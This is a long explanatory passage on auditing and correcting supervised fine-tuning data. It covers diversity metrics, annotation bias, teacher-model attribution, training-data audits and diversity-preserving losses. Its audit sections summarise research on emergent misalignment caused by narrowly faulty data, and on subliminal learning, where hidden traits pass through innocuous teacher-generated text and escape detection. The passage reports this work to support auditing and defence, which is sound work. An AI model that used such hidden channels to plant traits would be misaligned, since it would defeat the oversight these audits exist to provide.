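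Measured diversity also depends on which text is measured. A tag count based on s1K's prompts would be the same whether one model or 50 people had written the responses. Measuring prompts and responses separately would reveal a lack of diversity in the responses, which a single embedding of both could hide.

### What a score leaves out

No diversity score identifies what a dataset is missing. The Vendi score compares the items in a dataset only with one another, so it stays the same if method D replaces C in 10% of the traces and is just as different from A and B. A dataset in which every response takes the same side of a political question could also score well if the responses cover many subjects.

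Some measures compare a dataset with an outside reference. Facility location uses the collection the dataset came from, and InsTag uses a list of tags. But these references come from existing datasets and share their gaps. If nobody contributed prompts in a certain dialect to the collection, a perfectly representative sample won't contain any either, and the omission won't lower its score.

Rare varieties of language can distort a diversity score. Text in an unfamiliar dialect could look more diverse if the part-of-speech tagger labels it inconsistently, or less diverse if an embedding model gives all of it similar embeddings. To find missing viewpoints, dialects or methods, someone has to decide what the dataset should include and check for each item.

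## Auditing a dataset for bias and hidden sources

An audit can reveal faults that a diversity score would miss, such as wording that gives away the answer or an undocumented teacher model. An auditor who has the dataset can study its patterns directly, and one who also has the model can estimate which demonstrations affect its behaviour. Outsiders often have only the model and must infer from its outputs which data its developer used.

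### With the dataset

Suppose a company has bought 10,000 reasoning traces on legal questions. Each prompt describes a case and offers four possible answers, and each response contains a trace and the chosen answer. Fifty lawyers supposedly wrote 200 traces each, after reading instructions with eight sample traces. The company sets aside 2,000 traces for testing and runs four checks. The first three adapt the crowdworker experiments described earlier.

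| Check | What the auditor does | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Partial input | Trains a classifier to pick the answer from the four options without seeing the case | Accuracy above 27%, if each option is correct equally often |
| Instruction patterns | Finds the most common pattern in the eight samples and counts it in the purchased traces and in traces by lawyers who never saw the samples | A much higher share in the purchased traces |
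| Unseen writers | Trains a model on 40 lawyers' traces, tests it on the other ten lawyers' questions, and repeats this with random splits of the same size | A drop in accuracy larger than the differences between random splits |
| Source | Trains a classifier on traces of known origin and applies it to the purchased ones | More traces labelled as model-written than the classifier's errors would explain |

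Guessing would score 25% on the partial-input test. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so chance alone would rarely produce a score above 27%. A score of 28% would indicate a real but minor leak, while 42%, the figure for Malaviya and colleagues' crowdworkers, would be serious. The auditor can use pointwise mutual information to find the words responsible. The auditor can also give the classifier the first sentence of each trace. If it can pick the answer from that, some lawyers may have chosen an answer first and written the reasoning to fit, although good legal writing sometimes starts with the conclusion.

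For the instruction check, suppose six of the eight samples open with "The first issue is whether", and so do 60% of the purchased traces. Lawyers might write this way anyway, so the company asks ten other lawyers to write 20 traces each without seeing the samples. If only 20% of these traces open with the phrase, the samples probably explain much of the difference. The estimate is rough because the 200 new traces reflect only ten people's habits.

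If accuracy drops on unseen writers, the reason may be that those ten lawyers asked harder questions. The auditor can check this by moving some of their traces into the training data, as Geva and colleagues did.

### Recognising the teacher

Classifiers can accurately identify the source of a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

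| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Much of the signal is in word choice, but some of it survives translation, so the models also differ in what they include. An auditor who suspects that someone has paraphrased a dataset would need to train the classifier on paraphrased examples too.

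Student models inherit the habits of the models whose responses they are trained on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, and a classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier told them apart only 59.8% of the time.

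The method can mislead if the true source isn't among the options. A classifier trained without Grok's responses attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. In a similar test, the classifier assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's responses to Microsoft's Phi-4. As with the tool-using agents, such a resemblance doesn't show which model learned from the other.

For the legal traces, the auditor also needs verified human writing, because a classifier that knows only language models would assign every lawyer to one of them. Suppose that the classifier catches 95% of model-written traces, wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and flags 15% of the purchased traces. The share written by models, $\pi$, then satisfies

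$$0.15 = 0.95\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)$$

which gives $\pi \approx 0.14$, or about 1,400 traces. Around 170 of the 1,500 flagged traces would still be human work, so the company shouldn't accuse a lawyer on the basis of a single trace.

### With the dataset and the model

Finding a pattern in the data doesn't show that it affects the model. Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one demonstration, $z$, counted slightly more in training:

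$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\phi$ is a number that measures the behaviour, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the demonstration $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would increase $\phi$. Using this score avoids retraining the model once for every demonstration.

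In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half had faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow faults can make a model behave badly in general, a problem known as emergent misalignment. For each dataset, they scored the examples, removed the most influential ones and retrained a Qwen model. A language model judge then rated how "evil" the model's answers were, and the rating fell substantially for all four datasets.

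Ordinary influence functions tend to give higher scores to examples that share words with the test question. Kowal and colleagues therefore also measured influence on an internal direction that represents the trait, and this worked best on all four datasets. Both versions took almost 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples.

Influence scores may not carry over to another model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice (2026)* reports that the most influential examples differed between models, and it found no explanation for what made an example influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence score.

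Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a faster way to predict how a dataset will shift a model's character. A persona vector, $v$, is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. For each prompt $x$, the auditor compares the activations for the response in the dataset, $y$, with those for the model's own response, $y'$:

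$$I_{\text{pd}} = v^{\top}\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

A positive result means that the demonstration expresses more of the trait than the model already does, so training on it should strengthen the trait. The auditor can calculate this before any fine-tuning and average it over the dataset. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, about an eighth as long as influence functions, and the faster methods often identified harmful examples about as well. Leaving out the model's own response cut the time to 57 seconds, but that version can flag demonstrations that merely resemble what the model already writes.

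Persona vectors reveal only the traits an auditor thinks to test, but sparse autoencoders can help find unexpected patterns. These networks break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran each text through a Llama model and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features appeared. An auditor can then compare how common each feature is in two datasets, or look for unrelated features that often occur together.

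To test this, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the combinations, but a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. Comparing datasets with language models alone also cost two to eight times as much.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues also searched the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open model, and found that maths prompts in a particular format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The finished model had learned from this data to write the phrase in response to prompts in that format.

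The method is harder to use on long reasoning traces. The researchers analysed only texts under 2,048 tokens, about a third of the average length of R1's maths demonstrations. The method also counts a feature as present if it appears anywhere in a text, so longer traces will tend to have more features. Auditors should therefore compare traces of similar length.

### Reasoning that leads to biased answers

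A trace can lead to a biased answer without containing openly biased language. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 250,976 traces that Qwen and GPT-OSS models wrote for BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". A language model labelled each trace for six behaviours, including unsupported assumptions about a group and overthinking, which covers repeated second-guessing and returning to the same options more than three times.

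Only 0.72% of the Qwen answers were both wrong and in line with the stereotype. Overthinking was the best predictor of these answers. Unsupported assumptions about a group had no significant effect overall, but did have one on the ambiguous questions. When overthinking occurred together with such assumptions, or with outside claims about the groups, up to 30% of answers were biased, more than 40 times the average. Even so, an auditor who removed every trace with one of these combinations would discard at least seven harmless traces for every three biased ones.

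The labels are only partly reliable. The labelling model agreed well with human annotators on four behaviours but less well on two, and humans checked only about 100 traces. The traces were model outputs rather than demonstrations, and Ramineni and colleagues didn't train a student model on them. An auditor could use the labels to decide which demonstrations to read first, but it is still unknown whether removing the flagged ones would make a student model less biased.

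### With the model alone

A data owner may suspect that a company has trained a model on the owner's demonstrations without permission. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, but also to text that is easy to predict. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) accounts for this by comparing each suspected record with similar records that the developer definitely didn't use.

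They combine several measures, such as perplexity, into one score for each record, with higher scores for text the model seems to have seen. The p-value of a suspected record is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of unused records and $k$ is how many of them score at least as high. With 99 unused records, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The table shows how many of the records used in training the method caught at two false positive rates.

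| Data | Training | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic explanatory texts | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% |

The medical records are the closest to demonstrations, since the model trained on the answer to each question. A 1% false positive rate can produce many false accusations. If a developer used 1,000 of 10,000 suspected records, a test as accurate as the medical one would correctly flag about 535 and wrongly flag 90. A test as accurate as the one for synthetic texts would correctly flag only 152 and wrongly flag the same 90, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. Niu and colleagues therefore also provide a procedure that limits the expected share of false accusations to 10%.

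Showing that a developer used part of a collection is easier than showing which part. When half of a collection had been in the training data, a test of the whole collection detected this in at least 96.7% of cases for the synthetic texts and in every case for the medical records. The procedure for identifying individual records found about 75% of the medical records that had been used, but less than a third of the synthetic texts. When a tenth of the synthetic texts in a collection had been in the training data, the test of the whole collection detected this in only 9% to 26% of cases.

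These error rates depend on demanding assumptions. The auditor needs the model's probability for each token, access to the version from before fine-tuning, and some records already known to have been used or not used in training. The unused records must also resemble the suspected ones in everything except whether the model was trained on them. When Niu and colleagues included too many long answers in the comparison records, the share of false accusations exceeded 10% in collections where the developer had used only a tenth of the records.

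Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, audit a model using only the text it generates. They prompt it with neutral or empty requests, use its answers to write more varied prompts, and compare the output with the owner's data in meaning and distinctive vocabulary. A similarity score reliably above 0.5 counts as evidence that the developer used the data. In tests on medical and legal data, the method also worked when the developer had paraphrased the data or passed its content on through a teacher model.

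Huang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 95.62% and a false positive rate of 4.38%, averaged over a range of thresholds. They chose this range because it worked well on the same datasets, so the error rates on new data are probably higher. The two rates also add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the second were actually the rate of missed cases.

The test assumes that the owner's data differs measurably from other data the developer might have used, which may not hold for distilled demonstrations. If two companies collect R1's traces on similar problems, their datasets may be so alike that a model trained on one would also appear to have been trained on the other. The evidence also weakens when a developer mixes a small amount of the owner's data into a much larger set.

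### Traits that leave no visible trace

A dataset can affect a model in ways that no one would notice by reading the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from teacher-generated data that seems unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning.

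Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, where a setting called the rank determines the number of added parameters. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. Even at rank 32, it did so in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that had accompanied the training examples.

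In Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. That makes it less of a concern for developers who train this way, though most of these tests used two small models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service for these models works.

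The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That (2026)* trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a hidden preference. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to it, and by 18.1 when they contradicted it. A developer who has a model paraphrase human demonstrations could therefore pass on some of that model's traits, even if every paraphrase is accurate. So far, the evidence comes mainly from teachers and students built on the same model, and results for different models are mixed.

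Reading the data more carefully doesn't seem to help. According to *From Data to Behavior (2026)*, neither human annotators nor leading language models can effectively spot these signals. Specialised tools work in some cases. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning (2026)* describes a detector for traits carried by the model's representation of individual words, which scores above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But traits that are carried by other parts of the model and appear only under certain conditions remain a risk. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation (2026)* points out that some preventive methods work only if the developer already knows which trait to block.

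### What developers have to disclose

If inspecting the content isn't enough, an auditor needs to know which model wrote it so that they can test that model for unwanted traits. Most developers don't publish their demonstrations, and even public datasets often have incomplete documentation. *OpenDataArena* describes post-training data as a "black box" of uncertain provenance. It scores more than 120 public datasets on qualities such as difficulty and clarity, but these scores don't show who wrote the responses.

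The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The Commission's template covers post-training data, including demonstrations. Developers use it to report whether they trained on synthetic data and which general-purpose models on the market generated that data, which should reveal the teacher model in many cases of distillation.

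Developers don't have to publish the demonstrations, the instructions they gave annotators or the number of examples each person wrote, so an auditor couldn't use such a summary to run any of the four checks on the legal traces. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model are usually exempt as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as providers of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original, far more than supervised fine-tuning normally needs.

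California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets and say whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that produced it.

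## Correcting the data and the training

Developers can correct the three faults when collecting demonstrations, selecting them, fine-tuning the model, or running the finished model. Researchers have trained many models to test selection rules and new loss functions, but very few to test changes in how people write demonstrations.

### Changing how people write

Parmar and colleagues recommend making the examples in annotators' instructions more varied, to stop annotators from copying them. Dataset makers could supply many examples, have a language model rephrase them, or keep a growing pool and show each annotator a different random sample. Parmar and colleagues also advise checking for repeated word patterns during collection. In their small experiment, removing the examples altogether made the dominant patterns much rarer, but they didn't train a model on the resulting questions.

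Rotating the examples could fail if the pool fills up with the annotators' own work. If half of the first examples begin with "how long" and annotators copy them, about half of the new questions will also begin that way, so later annotators will see the same pattern in different words. The examples in the pool therefore need to be chosen partly for variety.

Geva and colleagues recommended in 2019 that different annotators write the training and test data. This is better tested, since their models did worse on questions by writers who were not in the training data. But it only corrects the test score, because the writers' habits remain in the training data. Limiting how much each person writes would reduce the effect of those habits. Suppose one person writes 24% of a dataset and opens 90% of their traces with method A, while everyone else opens 50% of theirs that way. Method A then opens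 about 60% of all traces. If that person were limited to 2% of the dataset, the share would be about 51%.

Recruiting more widely should also help, but the best-known example collected preferences rather than demonstrations. PRISM, the set of prompts on contested values that appeared in the Olmo 3 comparison, came from about 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked to language models and rated the responses. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on two sets of responses to the same prompts, one written by a narrow group of people and the other by a broad group.

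### Sampling prompts from root datasets

Reusing existing datasets can fill a new one with variants of the same few problems. To avoid this, Li, Shang and colleagues went back to the root datasets in their lineage graph. They favoured roots that many other datasets build on, considered subject area, and removed near-duplicates with MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of texts. This left 570,000 prompts, and they compared the Vendi score of this set with the scores of eight public datasets.

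| Dataset | Examples | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from roots | 570,000 | 452 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 438 |
| Hercules v1 | 463,000 | 397 |
| Tulu 3 SFT mixture | 939,000 | 376 |
| MegaScience | 1.2 million | 374 |
| TextbookReasoning | 651,000 | 284 |
| OmniThought-0528 | 301,000 | 163 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133 |
| MiroMind-M1 | 719,000 | 109 |

The new set scores more than three times as high as OpenThoughts3 with less than half as many prompts. Much of that gap probably comes from subject matter, since OpenThoughts3 covers only maths, code and science, and MiroMind-M1 covers only maths. The new set leads OpenHermes-2.5, a general dataset of similar size, by just 3%.

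Li, Shang and colleagues report diversity scores but no results from a model trained on these prompts, so it is unknown whether the prompts produce a better model. The prompts still need responses, and if a single teacher wrote all the responses, their style would be as uniform as before. The method also does not remove annotation bias in the roots. If crowdworkers copied a phrase from their instructions, going back to their original questions brings the phrase back.

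### Generating what a dataset lacks

Prismatic Synthesis adds new examples where a dataset is thin. Jung and colleagues developed it alongside G-Vendi, the diversity measure based on gradients. They began with 94,000 problems from OpenR1-Math and repeated three steps:

1. Sort the existing examples into clusters with similar gradients, using about one cluster for every 100 examples.
2. Show a language model five existing problems, ask for a new one, and have a reasoning model solve it.
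3. Keep the new example only if it belongs to one of the smaller half of the clusters.

Jung and colleagues also required at least two of three solutions to reach the same answer. They used the resulting million problems and solutions to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. It beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size on six of seven maths tests, averaging 75.3% against 72.8%. DeepSeek's model had learned from the full R1, while theirs learned from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

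That comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the two models differ in their problems, teachers and filters. A comparison of ways to generate data provides better evidence. Performance levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 examples with plain generation, or with personas to vary the problems, but kept rising with Prismatic Synthesis. Personas did best below 5,000 examples, so a small project may not need the more complicated method.

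The same approach produced 515,000 examples for natural language inference. A model trained on them averaged 74.3% on eight tests, against 66.2% for one trained on a mixture of SNLI, MultiNLI and a newer dataset, WANLI. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, the first model scored 92.4% and the second 80.2%. But a model trained only on WANLI, the dataset Jung and colleagues had started from, scored 89.3% on HANS, so most of that improvement came from the choice of starting data.

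Prismatic Synthesis has two limitations. Requiring solutions to agree removes problems that the teacher model solves inconsistently, which may be the most useful ones for training a student model. The method also still relies on a single teacher to write every solution.

Developers can instead vary the solutions by using several traces or teachers per problem. The studies described earlier mostly support this, though repeated samples from a single teacher helped mainly in maths.

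### How GEM and TOFU change the loss

The losses described here change how strongly each demonstration affects the model, without changing the data. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For each token in a demonstration, the ordinary loss raises that token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its probability.

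In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalises good alternatives. If the text reads "I like coffee", training also makes "tea" less likely. Their method, GEM, takes less probability from unlikely tokens and more from the strongest competitor. In the equivalent form that Klypa and Cherednichenko derived, the loss is

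$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\beta \log p_\beta(y)$$

Here $y$ is the token in the demonstration and $p_\beta$ is the model's distribution at temperature $\beta$, as defined earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, multiplies this by a weight that depends on $p$, the probability the model already gives the token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(p)\,\beta\log p_\beta(y) \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

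Training treats the weight $g(p)$ as a constant when calculating the gradient. The weight comes from focal loss, a method from computer vision that concentrates on examples a model handles poorly. With $\gamma = 2$, a token with probability 0.9 has 3% of its usual influence, while one with probability 0.1 has 122%.

Suppose a model opens with method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The table shows how one demonstration would change each method's logit, before multiplying by the learning rate, with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 2$.

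| Loss | Demonstration uses A: change in A, B, C | Demonstration uses C: change in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.40, −0.30, −0.10 | −0.60, −0.30, +0.90 |
| GEM | +0.31, −0.26, −0.05 | −0.69, −0.26, +0.95 |
| TOFU | +0.13, −0.10, −0.02 | −0.85, −0.31, +1.16 |

When the demonstration uses A, GEM lowers C's logit about half as much as the ordinary loss does, and TOFU about a fifth as much. Under TOFU, a demonstration using C raises C's logit nine times as much as a demonstration using A raises A's. Under the ordinary loss, it raises it about twice as much.

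If training ran until GEM's loss stopped falling, the model would give A 53%, B 32% and C 15%. An ideal model trained with the ordinary loss would produce the same distribution at a temperature of about 1.4, so raising the temperature alone might give some of GEM's benefit. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops well before the loss stops falling, so the two models may differ. TOFU doesn't minimise a standard measure of distance from the data, so its final shares are harder to predict.

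### What the new losses gain and cost

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses. GEM raised the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, from 0.42 to 0.76. Single responses were about as good as with ordinary SFT, but with 100 attempts per problem, the model solved 82.5% of the HumanEval programming problems instead of 75.5%. It also forgot less, losing an average of 0.3 points on six general tests, compared with 1.5 for ordinary SFT.

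Klypa and Cherednichenko compared several losses on the models they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. The table gives the results for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Lower overlap means more variety, and quality is a language model's rating out of 5.

| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, instructions | Quality, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
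| Ordinary loss | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU restored the variety of stories almost to the base model's level while lowering quality by 0.2 points. The last row shows why a method shouldn't be judged by diversity alone. λ-PR, another loss function meant to trade quality for variety, had by far the lowest overlap, but its responses were worse than the base model's.

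In mathematics, TOFU raised the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts in all nine combinations of model and test, but the average success rate of single attempts fell in eight. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the average rates as stagnant or slightly lower, but for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K the average fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, while the share solved at least once rose from 81.7% to 88.0%. This change may help a developer who can check many attempts automatically, but it would hurt a user who reads only one answer.

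### Protecting variety only where the model has a choice

In the solution to the baker's problem, a model can open in many ways, but after "48 − 39 =" only "9" is right. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore encourage variety only at some tokens. Their loss for one token is

$$\ell = -\log p + M\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the token in the demonstration. The switch $M$ is 1 if the model's two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the main version, the penalty applies to the 30% of tokens where the model is least certain.

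Chen, Liu and Meng say that the penalty pushes $p$ towards 0.5, but it can't do so on its own. The slope of the whole loss where the penalty applies is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p} + 2p - 1 = \frac{(2p+1)(p-1)}{p}$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 1, so raising the probability of the demonstrated token always lowers the loss. When $p$ is above 0.5, the penalty only weakens the pressure to raise it further. At $p = 0.8$, the penalty roughly halves that pressure, which makes it easier for the model to learn alternatives from other demonstrations.

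Chen, Liu and Meng tested whether variety helps later training by fine-tuning two models on 20,000 maths examples and then applying reinforcement learning. They compared their loss with GEM and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths tests and, for Llama, the overlap between responses to AIME problems.

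| Loss | Qwen 7B, after SFT | Qwen 7B, after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B, after SFT | Llama 3B, after reinforcement learning | Overlap, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 43.1 |
| DFT | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% | 51.3 |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% | 38.5 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% | 35.6 |

Models trained with DFT were the best straight after SFT but improved least afterwards. SED-SFT started slightly below the ordinary loss and finished one to two points above it. A developer who chose a loss by its accuracy straight after SFT would have picked DFT and ended up with a weaker model.

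Variety alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GEM also produced more varied responses than the ordinary loss, yet its models finished lower. SED-SFT's advantage is sensitive to its settings. When the penalty applied to 20% or 50% of tokens instead of 30%, the Llama model's final accuracy was within 0.1 points of the ordinary loss's, and at 80% it was 1.5 points lower. Both models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so they may already have lost much of their original variety.

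### Changing pretraining as well

A more ambitious method separates what a model writes about from how it writes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) puts a short description in front of each pretraining document, listing features such as its topic, its field and the people in it. During SFT, each demonstration has a similar description, but the loss covers only the response. The finished model first writes a description, drawing on the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes a response that fits it.

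In a story-writing test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model recovered about 85% of the variety in meaning that ordinary SFT had removed. Diversity also improved with model size, whereas larger models lost more of it under ordinary SFT. However, the method has to begin in pretraining, so it doesn't help a company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

### Asking for several answers

People who can't retrain a model can change the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of diversity to preference data, because annotators tend to favour familiar text. To counter this, they ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

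Leaving the random choice to software makes sense, because instruction-tuned models are very bad at making it themselves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model told to answer "5" 70% of the time and "4" 30% of the time answered "5" in all 200 attempts at a temperature of 1. When the model answered opinion questions in the role of various people, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the 100 combinations of person and question.

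Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measures how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model eventually lists. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% when simply asked for all of them and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. However, listing answers to factual questions is easier than inventing varied stories.

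Prompting also can't restore everything that training removed. Springer and colleagues asked Qwen and Llama models to brainstorm ideas first or to write several different stories in one response. Writing several stories helped most, but the results were still less varied than the base models'. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the prompt or the sampling settings was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods that diversify a small set of answers begin to produce repeats when someone keeps asking for more.

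### Where variety does harm

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types according to which differences between responses matter. A user who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country wants the same correct answer every time. A maths problem should have one final answer but can have several methods, while stories should differ in plot, setting or tone.

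Models asked for five "different" responses to questions with a single right answer gave about two distinct answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When models first identified the type of task and were then prompted for the matching kind of variety, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave one answer to the factual questions and two or three distinct methods for maths problems, where the general request had produced no such variety. This depends on recognising the task correctly, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and two smaller open models only about half the time.

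Jain and colleagues also question whether variety must reduce quality. A general reward model scored the varied responses lower, but judges with a checklist for each task found little difference in quality. The diversity scores may be somewhat too high, since the judges used the same definitions of variety as the prompts. However, their judgments had a correlation of at least 0.9 with those of 11 people who had not seen the definitions.

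Mixing several styles in training data might make each one harder to learn. Research on how closely training data matches the student model's own writing gives some reason to expect this, and LIMA deliberately kept its responses in one style. However, the benefit of using several teachers suggests otherwise. An experiment that varied style while keeping the reasoning fixed would help to settle the question.

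Balancing a dataset by one attribute can also hide a gap in another. Jung and colleagues compared training on varied personas with training on varied reasoning, and the personas still performed worse when the data grew from 10,000 to 50,000 examples. At the larger size, the model trained on varied reasoning reached 63% of the reference model's performance, while the one trained on varied personas reached 42%, even though the persona dataset still scored slightly higher on embedding-based diversity.

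### Matching the correction to the fault

The table pairs each fault with the corrections that address its cause.

| Fault | Correction | Test by training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators copy their instructions | Varied or rotating examples | None cited here |
| A few people write most of the data | A limit on each person's share; separate writers for test data | Only of separate test writers |
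| Prompts repeat the same sources | Sampling from root datasets | None reported |
| Kinds of problem or method are missing | Prismatic Synthesis; several methods per problem | Yes, mainly in maths |
| One teacher wrote every response | Several teachers | Yes, but the choice of teachers may explain some of the benefit |
| Training suppresses rare patterns | GEM, TOFU or SED-SFT | Yes, with mixed results in maths |

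If a finished model never uses method C, the developer first has to find out where it was lost. If the model still gives C some probability but a low temperature hides it, raising the temperature or asking for several methods may be enough. If C appears in the demonstrations but the model hardly learned it, a different loss could help. If only the base model used C, a loss that limits forgetting might preserve it, but adding demonstrations of C would be more reliable. If neither the base model nor the data contains C, someone who knows the method has to write it down, or a different teacher has to supply it.

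The new losses are a poor remedy for annotation bias. If 90% of a set of legal traces open with "The first issue is whether" because the lawyers copied it from their instructions, GEM or TOFU may make the model more likely to use other openings, but neither loss distinguishes a copied phrase from a useful one. TOFU could also strengthen a rare bad habit, because it gives extra weight to anything the model assigns low probability, including mistakes.
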